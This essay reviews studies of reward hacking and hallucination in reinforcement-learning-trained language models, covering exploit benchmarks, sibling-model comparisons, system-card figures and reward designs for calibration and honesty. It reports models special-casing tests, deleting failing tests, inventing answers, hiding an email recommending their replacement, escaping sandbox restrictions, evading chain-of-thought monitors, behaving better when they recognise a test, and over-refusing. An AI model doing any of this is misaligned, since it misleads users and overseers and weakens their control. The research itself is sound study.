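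Harder tasks also change the comparison between reasoning and chat models. R1-Zero's exploit rate is 23 times V3's on standard tasks but only about 6 times V3's on hard tasks, although the absolute difference grows from about 13 to about 18 percentage points. A chat model's near-zero exploit rate on easy tasks may therefore be partly due to how easy the tasks are.

Exploit rates also rose with chain length, most sharply at five steps. Thaman points out that the fifth step is the first checked against data hidden from the model, so the model can no longer confirm that its work is right. This explanation is plausible, but each model attempted only five chains of each length. One exploited chain changes a model's rate at that length by 20 percentage points, so the curves for individual models carry little information.

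Thaman then closed the loopholes with changes that included removing the grader's data from the model's reach, protecting the scoring files, checking intermediate steps and randomising file names. Together they cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. The most effective single change, protecting the files and reading submissions strictly, cut it to 3.8%. The models solved almost as many tasks as before, 82.8% against 83.2%, so most of the exploits seem to have been unnecessary. The experiment changed only the environment, so it gives no reason to think the models became less inclined to cheat elsewhere.

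### Do the percentages fit the sample?

A problem with the benchmark's numbers limits how precisely they should be read. Thaman gave each model ten instances from each of the four families. Scoring the six steps of each instance separately makes 240 observations, and 35 chains bring the total to 275. The confidence intervals are consistent with this total. For example, zero exploits in 275 observations gives an upper limit of 1.3%, which Thaman reports for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

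The reported percentages are inconsistent with 275 observations. One exploit would be 0.4% and two would be 0.7%, so no whole number of exploits gives the 0.6% reported for V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of the 13 rates on standard tasks, only the two zeros and o4-mini's 8.4% correspond to a whole number of exploits.

The results for single task families are even less consistent with the task counts. V3 supposedly exploited 0.4% of the data-processing tasks, but that family has only 60 separately scored steps, so a single exploit would give a rate of 1.7%. Even if all 35 chains came from this family, the lowest possible nonzero rate would be 1.1%.

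The 13 rates in the table also don't match the 6.5% average that Thaman uses as the starting point for the hardened environment; they average 4.6%. An undisclosed weighting scheme or additional runs might explain all of these discrepancies, and the run logs that Thaman promises to release could settle the question.

The main contrast between R1-Zero and V3 probably holds. R1-Zero's rate corresponds to about 38 exploits and V3's to about two, a difference too large for rounding to explain. V3's scores by task family, the order among the low scorers, and the exact size of the improvement from hardening are too uncertain to support conclusions.

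### What separates V3 from R1-Zero

DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share a network design and pretraining, so the design can't explain their different exploit rates. But they differ in more than reinforcement learning. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained network, without first fine-tuning it on demonstrations, while V3 went through the usual tuning for an assistant.

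The gap may therefore come partly from the training DeepSeek left out of R1-Zero. A model that was never trained to behave like an assistant may not have learned that forging a report is unacceptable. Thaman acknowledges that the two models differ in all of their post-training and calls the result an association with training dominated by reinforcement learning.

V3 was also trained with reinforcement learning, although Thaman describes its training as focused on SFT. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 describes fine-tuning on reasoning examples generated by an internal R1 model, followed by reinforcement learning with GRPO. Some of the rewards came from rules that check answers, as in RLVR. The gap between the two models may therefore understate the effect of reinforcement learning, because both had some. But training with verifiable rewards doesn't always lead to frequent exploitation, since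 V3 exploited a leaky environment less than 1% of the time.

Thaman did not include the finished R1, which would have been a more informative sibling to compare with R1-Zero because DeepSeek gave it demonstrations and broader tuning as well as reinforcement learning. If R1 had scored close to R1-Zero, the tuning that R1-Zero lacked could not explain much.

The comparisons within the other companies are weaker evidence than they seem. Thaman reports that the model with more emphasis on reasoning had the higher rate at all four. For Anthropic, however, Thaman compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as the reasoning model, with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) also introduces as a hybrid reasoning model. Google's pair has the same flaw, since Gemini 2.5 Flash can also reason at length before it answers.

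Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are a fairer comparison. The newer model still has the higher rate, but with 275 observations each, that means about 11 exploits for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gap between GPT-4o and all four of OpenAI's reasoning models is much larger. Rates also rise from o1 to o3, but OpenAI has not said how much reinforcement learning each model had, so the rise can't show that more reinforcement learning leads to more hacking.

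### Four open pairs in eight settings

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested R1 in one of their four sibling pairs. They built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its user or developer would not want. Two of the settings use programming problems, one with easy problems and the other with hard ones. In each problem, the researchers changed one test to expect a wrong output, then gave the model three attempts with feedback. A correct program fails that test, so a model that passes every test has almost certainly fitted its code to the wrong output. This is close to the special-casing that Anthropic described.

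In the third coding setting, the model has to complete several small tasks and save the answers, but the file describing one task is empty. A simple script checks only that every answer exists and has the right format. The model games the task if it invents an answer without mentioning the empty file. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this by summarizing an article it had never seen, after reading the script and finding that it checked only for existence and format.

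The other five settings involve no code:

- A customer-service agent can avoid bad ratings by giving the rating link less often to angry customers.
- An email assistant can hide a message that recommends replacing it with a better assistant.
- A sales agent can reach its quota by recording a sale that doesn't count.
- In one multiple-choice test, the prompt reveals that the grader will give the most points to a particular wrong answer.
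- In the other, the model chooses between a harmful action with a high reward and a harmless one without.

Across the four pairs, the model with more reinforcement learning had an exploit rate 32% to 170% higher in relative terms. The rate rose in seven of the eight settings. It rose by an average of 301% in the coding settings, to about four times its earlier level, and by 43% in the others.

The difference between coding and other work makes sense if training is responsible, because developers train these models heavily on mathematics and code. But the 301% figure probably overstates the change in the models' inclination to cheat, because the siblings that were too weak to cheat in the data-entry setting lower the starting rate. The 43% average outside coding is smaller but more surprising, because those settings look nothing like a mathematics problem with a checkable answer.

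Some of the measures outside coding are debatable. A model that picks a wrong answer after the prompt has told it which answer scores best may have interpreted the prompt as a request for that answer. The customer-service and email settings compare how often the model withholds something in two situations and count any negative difference as zero, so random variation can push a low score up but not below zero. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues accept that some settings may be ambiguous, but point out that most of them have at least one model with a low exploit rate. This is a reasonable reply, since it shows that the intended behaviour can be recognised.

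The exploit rate increased least, by 32%, between the two OLMo 3 models. The earlier one had already been trained to imitate the reasoning of QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, so it may have picked up some of their behavior. That makes it a poor stand-in for a chat model, but comparing the two OLMo models helps control for style because both write out long reasoning. The exploit rate still rose after further preference training and reinforcement learning.

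The DeepSeek pair had the next smallest increase, 56%, far below the 23-fold difference that Thaman found between V3 and R1-Zero. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, and a 23-fold increase is possible only when the first model almost never hacks. Still, one would expect this contrast if the additional tuning given to R1 but not R1-Zero reduces hacking. Checking this would require running V3, R1 and R1-Zero on the same tasks.

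Both studies find more hacking in the models with more reinforcement learning, and because their weaknesses differ, their agreement is more valuable than either result alone. Thaman's tasks are realistic and have honest solutions, but the reported percentages don't fit the sample and only one pair of models shares a network. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues have four such pairs, but several of their settings are artificial and the early models are sometimes too weak to cheat. The size of the increase in hacking is still very uncertain.

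### More reasoning or different training

A reasoning model writes more before it acts, so it might hack more just because it has more room to find a loophole. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested this by varying how much each model reasoned. They compared limits of 2,480 and 16,000 tokens for two Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the developers' "low" and "high" settings for OpenAI's models and Gemini 3 Pro.

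All six models had a higher exploit rate overall with more reasoning, but for three of them the error bars overlapped. The effect was largest in OpenAI's models. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced its exploit rate. For instance, with a larger reasoning allowance, the Claude models recorded fewer invalid sales, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded more.

With reasoning switched off, the Claude models' exploit rates were as high as at any other setting, or higher. If long reasoning were the main cause, these runs should have had the lowest rates. The result fits better with a habit learned in training that the model can act on with or without reasoning first. But it covers only two models, both with low exploit rates, so it can't rule out a larger role for reasoning in models such as o3.

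Explicit instructions had more effect here than in METR's experiment. A prompt that prohibited the specific exploit lowered the rate for every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose rate was already low. It almost eliminated invalid sales but reduced special-casing much less. Giving models an alternative to cheating also worked in some settings. When the data-entry prompt told models to skip any task they couldn't complete, they all invented answers less than 3% of the time, except Grok 4, which did so 7% of the time. Some of the apparent tendency to cheat may therefore be reluctance to leave a task unfinished.

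The same way out helped less on the programming problems, where special-casing persisted. Prohibiting a specific exploit is also easier in an experiment than in real use, where the developer may not know which loophole the model will find.

### Low rates in Claude models

Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped make reward hacking well known, but its ranking varies across these studies. It and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest exploit rates among the leading models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested, while it ranked seventh of 13 in Thaman's benchmark.

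Most of the disagreement arises because the studies compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with different models. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared it mainly with other reasoning models, such as o3 and Grok 4, while Thaman also included chat models. All six models below Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Thaman's ranking are either chat models, newer Claude models or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every OpenAI reasoning model scored higher. Both studies therefore suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked less than its main rivals, but Thaman's also suggests that it hacked more than the chat model it replaced.

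The two Claude 4.5 models are the clearest exception to a simple link between reasoning training and hacking. Both can reason at length, but neither exploited a standard task. Low capability doesn't explain this, because both solved more tasks than most of the other models, and Opus 4.5 had the highest success rate of all 13 models. A model can evidently go through extensive post-training and still hack very little on tasks of this kind.

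Their scores don't show how Anthropic achieved this. It may have used better graders, penalised hacks or trained the models more broadly on how to behave. Some of Sonnet 4.5's good conduct may also depend on recognising a test. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the model's tendency to remark that it was probably being tested, and found that it misbehaved more in some scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour. Thaman's prompts do not mention evaluation, but a folder of tasks with a checking script next to it is a fairly strong hint that the model is being tested.

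### The makers' figures in 2026

Newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI still hack, but less than their predecessors on most of the tests their makers report. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes coding tasks that have no legitimate solution, so the right response is to report the problem. On these tasks, Mythos Preview hacked less often than every earlier Claude model, with and without a prompt discouraging it.

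Anthropic shows these results only as a chart. *Section 4a*, an online summary of the assessment, gives them as 37.5% without the prompt and 20.0% with it, compared with 45.0% and 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5, the model before Opus 4.6, had a rate of 0% in Thaman's benchmark, but those tasks can be solved honestly, so a capable model has little to gain from a hack. On an impossible task, a hack is the only way to appear successful, so a rate near zero on solvable tasks is little evidence of how a model will behave on impossible ones. The impossible-task figures also warrant some caution, since Anthropic (2025) had to correct those it first published for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

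The improvement was larger when the models operated a computer through its graphical interface. The tasks again had no honest solution. For example, a user might ask the model to forward an email that does not exist, and a model that hacks would write the email itself and forward it. When instructed not to hack, Mythos Preview did so in 3.8% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 31.6%, according to the same summary.

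Anthropic also looked for hacks during Mythos Preview's training, using other models to summarise several hundred thousand transcripts. In about 0.05% of training episodes, the model tried to get around network restrictions to download material that would shorten its task, and in about 0.01% it succeeded. In about 0.2%, it gained more access to the computer than the task allowed, or recovered information that had been deliberately hidden from it. A training run contains a great many episodes, so even these small percentages represent many incidents. The model also sometimes deleted failing tests instead of fixing the underlying fault, similar to behaviour Anthropic had reported in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

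Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports further progress on related behaviour. In an automated audit, the model was less likely than earlier ones to ignore explicit restrictions or falsely claim that it had finished a task. However, its overall score for misaligned behaviour was slightly worse than Claude Opus 5's, and during an outside test it exploited a flaw in its isolated environment to read files it was not supposed to reach.

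OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar trend using different measures. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 programming tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found Astra better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. Neither result measures the rate of test tampering, because the flags cover many kinds of misconduct and a model can tamper with tests without leaving the scope of its assignment.

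OpenAI credits the improvement partly to changes in how it grades answers during reinforcement learning, which fits the reward-hacking explanation. But it also changed the pretraining data, so the gain can't be attributed to grading alone. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and that it can sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers instruct it to. A monitor that reads the chain of thought would therefore flag fewer cases even if the model's behavior hadn't changed.

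## How right-or-wrong scoring teaches a model to guess

A model needs access to its tests to tamper with them, but not to benefit from guessing. The ordinary reward of 0 or 1 already gives a guess a higher average score than an admission of ignorance. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly. A guess earns 1 point a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.2. "I don't know" never matches the expected answer, so it always earns 0. A wrong answer also earns 0, so guessing has the higher average whenever the model has any chance of being right.

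A penalty for wrong answers can reverse this. If an error costs *L* points, a guess that is right with probability *p* earns on average

$$p - (1-p)L$$

With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer and a 20% chance of success, guessing has an expected score of 0.2 − 2.4 = −2.2, so the model does much better to abstain and score 0. The two options have equal expected scores when *p* = *L*/(1 + *L*), where *p* is the chance of success and *L* is the penalty. Guessing is therefore worthwhile only above 50% confidence with a penalty of 1, 75% with a penalty of 3, and 90% with a penalty of 9.

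These averages show which policy is best under each rule, but the training algorithm works on groups of answers. Suppose a model attempts the same question eight times. It abstains four times and guesses four times, and one guess is right. The average reward is 1/8, so the right guess has an advantage of +7/8, while each wrong guess and each abstention has an advantage of −1/8. The advantages sum to +1/2 for the four guesses and −1/2 for the four abstentions.

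The calculation is the same as for hacks, with a guess in place of the hack and abstention in place of an honest attempt that never passes. If the model abstains in a share *a* of its attempts, the expected advantage of a guess is *a* × *p*, up to a factor that depends on the group size. The advantage is zero if the model never abstains, because training can't discourage something that doesn't occur. It is also zero if the question has no right answer, because every attempt then scores 0. The reward therefore doesn't directly teach a model to answer unanswerable questions. If RLVR has that effect, the habit must carry over from questions that the model can sometimes answer.

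### Errors from pretraining and errors from scoring

The general argument comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which makes separate claims about pretraining and scoring. Only the claim about scoring concerns a reward like the one in RLVR.

The pretraining claim is that a network will produce some falsehoods even if its training text contains none. The proof links writing true statements to recognising them. Take a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half plausible errors chosen at random, and ask which are which. Any language model can serve as the judge: a statement counts as valid if the model assigns it a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that often misjudges such statements must also often generate false ones:

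$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err<sub>iiv</sub> is its error rate when judging whether statements are valid ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The fraction is the ratio of valid statements to possible errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is.

For birthdays, the fraction in the bound is small, because each person has one correct birthday and 364 incorrect ones. No pattern links names to dates, so a network can't recognise the birthday of someone who never appears in its training text. If it is well calibrated and gives a date, the date will usually be wrong. Kalai and colleagues also show that the error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the network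 should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely get a capital city wrong, because the text repeats those facts many times.

This bound applies to networks fresh from pretraining, which pushes δ towards zero, but later training can raise it. A model that answers "I don't know" to every question makes no errors, which is consistent with the bound because δ is then large. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, treats hallucination as avoidable because a model can abstain.

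The scoring claim is meant to explain why hallucinations survive the later stages of training. If a grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, guessing has a better expected score than abstaining, however unsure the model is. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine score this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers use these scores to help choose data, methods and finished models, so their choices favour models that guess.

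That argument concerns how developers choose between finished models, and it extends easily to RLVR. The RLVR reward is the same kind of grader, but it acts on every training answer, so one would expect it to push harder towards guessing. Chat models are also pushed to guess, because developers select them by the same benchmarks and the people who rate their answers may prefer a confident reply to one that admits uncertainty. The argument gives a reason to expect more guessing from reasoning models, but no estimate of how much more.

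A proof about the best response also doesn't show that training will find it. Vempala, who co-wrote the paper, called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk on it, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The version published in *Nature* in April 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment, but it concerns developers' incentives. The researchers gave four leading reasoning models 4,326 short factual questions and tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. With the safeguard, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but its score with a one-point penalty for each error rose from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. When the question stated the penalty for errors, versions of the safeguard improved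 every model's score at every penalty tested, including zero.

### Refusals after mathematics training

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested what the reward does in training. They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, two pretrained only and two chat models, on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They used PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO. Each question came with an instruction to write "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. The problems in the standard runs were meant to be solvable, so a refusal earned 0, the same as a wrong answer.

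The researchers then measured how often the models refused questions that have no answer. Some were math problems with a missing or contradictory condition. In one, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the problem gives the average of the rest. The test version omits the original condition that the numbers begin with 1, so many answers are possible. A model trained in the standard way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. Another set, SelfAware, consists of factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens live.

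Refusals fell in all four models on all three test sets, in some cases by more than 80%. On UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems written by people, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the questions before training and 8% afterwards. This would be expected if the models learned from solvable problems that refusing is never rewarded and applied that to unsolvable ones.

The models were not cautious even before training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already tried to answer 70% of the UMWP questions, so training removed most of a fairly weak habit of refusing. The measure is also strict, because a response counted as a refusal only if its final answer was the phrase "I don't know". A response that pointed out the missing condition in other words counted as a failure.

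In a second set of runs, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave the model a reward of 1 for refusing to answer them. The model received no reward for answering an unanswerable problem or refusing a solvable one.

| Model | Refusals on UMWP, standard training | Refusals on UMWP, 10% unanswerable | Refusals on SelfAware, standard training | Refusals on SelfAware, 10% unanswerable |
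|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

Three of the models ended up refusing most of the unanswerable questions, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused far more than it had before any reinforcement learning. The smallest model barely changed on mathematics until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training data.

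The loss of accuracy was usually small. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 90% to 85% on grade-school mathematics and stayed at 72% on a harder set. The largest drop was 10 percentage points, for the smallest model on a contest with only 40 problems. Faulty data may explain some of the loss. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the unanswerable versions, and when two of the researchers checked a sample, only about 87% were correct. Training therefore probably rewarded models for refusing some problems they could have solved.

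These runs are good evidence that reinforcement learning does not destroy refusal by itself, since the same algorithm can also increase it. The mixed runs changed both the problems and the reward, but the models would have learned little from unanswerable problems if no response to them was rewarded. The reward for refusing is therefore the more likely cause of the increase.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge, but this is less clear. The reward still favoured guessing on any solvable problem that a model was unsure about, so it trained the models to spot defective questions, which is a different skill. The factual test, SelfAware, contained only questions that a model should refuse, while all the tests of answerable questions were in mathematics and physics. A model that said "I don't know" to every question outside those subjects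 would have scored perfectly on SelfAware, so the 99% result may partly reflect excessive refusal.

### A reward for honest confidence

A model can also answer an uncertain question honestly by giving its best guess along with the chance that it is right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to do this with a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 with each answer, and the reward is

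$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The subtracted term is the Brier score, which meteorologists have long used to grade forecasts. It is small when the model is confident and right or doubtful and wrong.

Take the question that the model has a 20% chance of getting right. If it states a confidence of 0.2, it earns 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 when it is right and −0.04 when it is wrong, which averages 0.04. If it states a confidence of 1, it earns 1 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong, which averages −0.6. For any chance of success *p*, the average works out as

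$$p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

The second term is zero only when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right, so the model earns the most reward by reporting its confidence honestly. The remaining reward, *p*², grows with that chance, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

This last property depends on the scoring rule. A model might try to look well calibrated by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence in it. Under RLCR, which uses the Brier score, that earns exactly 0, less than the 0.04 average for an honest guess at 20% confidence. If RLCR used the logarithmic score, another standard way to grade forecasts, the honest guess would average about −0.30. The deliberate wrong answer would still earn 0, so it would be the better choice.

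Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two passages. They removed one or both of those passages from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence to answer. They used the ordinary correctness reward in one run and RLCR in another. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so 0 is perfect. The unfamiliar tasks are six other datasets of factual, scientific and mathematical questions.

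| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, unfamiliar tasks | Calibration error, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and reduced accuracy by less than a percentage point. On unfamiliar tasks, its calibration error was still substantial, but less than half that of ordinary RLVR. Training on mathematics gave similar results, with a calibration error of 0.26 for RLVR and 0.10 for RLCR.

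Ordinary RLVR lowered calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.37, but seemingly only because the model became more accurate. After training, it was wrong 37% of the time, which matches its calibration error. The two figures also match on the unfamiliar tasks, at 46%, as they would if the model stated nearly full confidence in every answer. Before training, adding accuracy to calibration error gives an average confidence of about 93%, so RLVR seems to have made the model slightly more confident overall.

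The probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answers still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, even though its stated confidence did so no better than chance. Damani and colleagues also trained a second model to judge the first one's answers, and its confidence estimates had an error of only 0.07 on HotpotQA. Much of the information needed for calibration was therefore available, but the ordinary reward gave no credit for reporting it.

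The two runs differed in more than the reward. RLCR training also required the model to write an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence figure, while the RLVR model stated its confidence only in the evaluation. When the researchers asked the RLVR model for the same analysis in the evaluation, its error on HotpotQA fell only to 0.34. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's error rose only to 0.09. The written analysis therefore explains little of the gap. Neither test measures the effect of practice at stating confidence without a reward for accuracy, but such practice alone seems unlikely to make the figures accurate.

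### When a bluff pays better than an attempt

In the experiments so far, the honest response was either an abstention or a confidence figure. Sometimes the honest response takes more work than the dishonest one. Suppose a developer asks a model whether a program is correct. If the model says the program has a bug and gives an input on which it fails, a checker can run the program on that input to confirm the bug. But tests can't confirm that a program is correct, so a developer who rewards the answer "correct" whenever the tests find no fault will also reward it when the tests miss a bug.

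Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, published in November, worked out when such a reward teaches a model to bluff. It pays *b* for the uncheckable verdict, "correct", and *r* for a bug report with an input that the checker accepts. A report that fails the check earns nothing. On a buggy program, the bluff earns *b* every time. If the model finds a working input with probability *p*, an honest attempt earns *pr* on average. The simple prediction is that honesty survives when

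$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

The algorithm's updates push the model in the same direction. Under the rule for when hacks spread, an update on any group that contains both responses favours the one that earns the higher average reward. In training runs of one programming model, *b* was 0.3 and *p* was 0.735, so the threshold for *r* was about 0.41. With *r* below the threshold, at 0.388, the share of buggy programs that the model identified fell from 66% to 0% within 20 training steps. With *r* above it, at 0.817, the share was 74% after 100 steps.

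Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven conditions, using models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Four conditions used Datalog, a simple logic language. The model had to decide whether a set of facts and rules implied a given statement, and the reward deliberately credited an unproved "yes". In the table, "two-step" and "three-step" give the proof depth. A "pretrained on proofs" model first went through a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded only valid proofs and refutations, which raised *p*. Two other conditions used programs, and one used grade-school mathematics with the option of abstaining. A run counted as collapsed if the model gave the honest response in at most 20% of the relevant cases at the end, and as survived if it did so in at least 60%.

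| Condition | *p* before training | Nearest ratio *pr*/*b* at which every run collapsed | Nearest ratio at which every run survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, two-step | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Datalog, two-step, pretrained on proofs | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, three-step | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Datalog, three-step, pretrained on proofs | 0.77 | none found | 1.07 |
| Programs, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
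| Programs, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Mathematics with abstention | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which is impressive for a rule with no fitted constants. But the table locates the threshold only roughly. Most entries are based on one or two runs, and for programs the threshold could be anywhere between 0.95 and 2.

The collapsed models seem to have kept the knowledge they stopped reporting. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to predict from the two-step Datalog model's internal activity whether a statement followed from the rules. When they applied the same classifier to ten collapsed models, it still ranked almost all true cases above false ones, although the models now answered "yes" to nearly everything. This supports the word "bluff", at least for this task, because training changed the models'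 answers without erasing the internal distinction between true and false cases.

In the mathematics condition, the safe choice is instead to abstain. Saying "I don't know" earns 0, a correct answer earns 1, and an error incurs a penalty *L*. Collapse here means falsely claiming not to know. Adding *L* to every payoff gives the same problem as before, with *b* = *L* and *r* = 1 + *L*. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the threshold penalty is about 2.3. The ratios in the table correspond to penalties of roughly 3, at which the model kept answering, and 9, at which it stopped almost completely.

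That last result complicates the case for penalties. By the break-even formula, a penalty of 9 should make a model answer only when it is at least 90% sure. A model that is right 70% of the time probably has at least a 90% chance on many easy questions, but this one learned in training to abstain on nearly all of them. A penalty can therefore stop a model from guessing too much but make it answer too rarely, if the model responds to its average success rate instead of its chance of being right on each question. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in an evaluation's instructions, so this result is not direct evidence against their proposal. But developers could not safely put the same penalty into a training reward without checking its effect.

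### Where the simple rule fails

The rule uses the success rate measured before training, but training can change that rate. Just below the threshold, the model starts to bluff more, while its remaining honest attempts get better. If they improve enough before they become too rare, honest work again earns more reward than bluffing, and the model recovers. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race. In the two-step Datalog runs at a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell sharply in all four models, then recovered to between 68% and 85%.

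To check that improvement caused the recovery, the researchers trained matching models with a lottery. It rewarded honest verdicts at random, as often as the checker would have rewarded the starting model, whether or not the supporting evidence was valid. The average reward was therefore the same at the start, but better attempts earned nothing extra. All four lottery models collapsed. This comparison isolates one feature of the reward more cleanly than any other in these four studies. It also shows that the average reward at the start doesn't determine how a run ends.

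Just above the threshold, the rule fails in a different way. Half of the training programs really are correct, and on these the model learns to answer "correct". Updates from one program also affect the verdict on others, so the lesson spreads to buggy programs. Bottman and Oblomkov add a term for this effect, and the condition for an update to make the model more honest becomes

$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa$$

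Here κ is the pull from the correct programs relative to the pull from the buggy ones, and *p̃* is the success rate weighted toward programs where the model still gives both verdicts. κ shrinks as the model settles on a verdict for each correct program. Until then, a model can become less honest even though honesty earns more reward on every buggy program. At a ratio of 1.25, the Qwen programming model stopped identifying any bugs within 30 steps, and its rate had recovered to only 39% by step 100.

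Removing the correct programs from training eliminated the dip, but nothing then discouraged the model from calling everything buggy, and after 30 steps it rejected every correct program in the test. Rewarding bug reports very highly had a similar effect. At a ratio of 3, the two programming models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs after 100 steps, down from 80% and 74% before training. At a ratio of 2, just below the ceiling of about 2.2 that the researchers had predicted, both models still recognised nearly four fifths. So a reward can push a model from false reassurance into false alarms, and on programs the range of ratios between the two was fairly narrow.

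These thresholds also depend on details of the algorithm. The usual form of GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, but Bottman and Oblomkov did not. They calculate that doing so would lower the threshold on two-step Datalog to a ratio of about 0.77, the point where *r* equals *b*. A developer therefore can't assume that the numbers in the table apply to another training set-up.

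### From small models to large ones

Bottman and Oblomkov give the strongest evidence that the reward can cause bluffing, because they started from the same model, changed only the reward and got opposite results. But they designed their reward to allow bluffing, and when they rewarded only verdicts with valid evidence, the Datalog models stayed at least 90% honest. Shi and colleagues used an ordinary mathematics reward, so their result is closer to normal practice, although their comparison separates the causes less cleanly.

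The models in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters. The arithmetic of guessing is the same for larger models, but they may respond to it differently. A larger model may be better at telling which questions it will get right, which would help it decline the ones it would probably get wrong when wrong answers are penalized. If earlier training has given it a firmer habit of admitting ignorance, right-or-wrong scoring could weaken that habit more, but later training on human preferences or honesty may also restore it. Commercial training mixes many tasks and rewards, and none of these experiments shows how much a right-or-wrong reward contributes to the result.

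The trained habits spread beyond the training tasks. In Shi and colleagues' runs, mathematics training reduced refusals of unanswerable factual questions, such as where aliens live. In Damani and colleagues' runs, HotpotQA training worsened calibration on other subjects. This matters for hallucination because developers mostly use RLVR for mathematics and code, while users complain about invented facts. But refusing an unanswerable question is a different task from writing an accurate biography, and neither study measured how often a model invented facts in long answers.

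Large models guess too readily. Kalai and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 how errors and abstentions would be scored. When the scoring was equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 for each error, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining every time. Since the models had been told the scoring rules, they either misjudged their chances of being right or failed to act on them. Either problem could naturally result from training that never penalized errors, but the experiment couldn't test this explanation because it didn't include versions of these models trained with a different reward.

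Chat models can also become overconfident after reinforcement learning, and this was seen before today's reasoning models existed. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the pretrained model was well calibrated and became noticeably less so after reinforcement learning.

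## Factual errors measured in reasoning models and chat models

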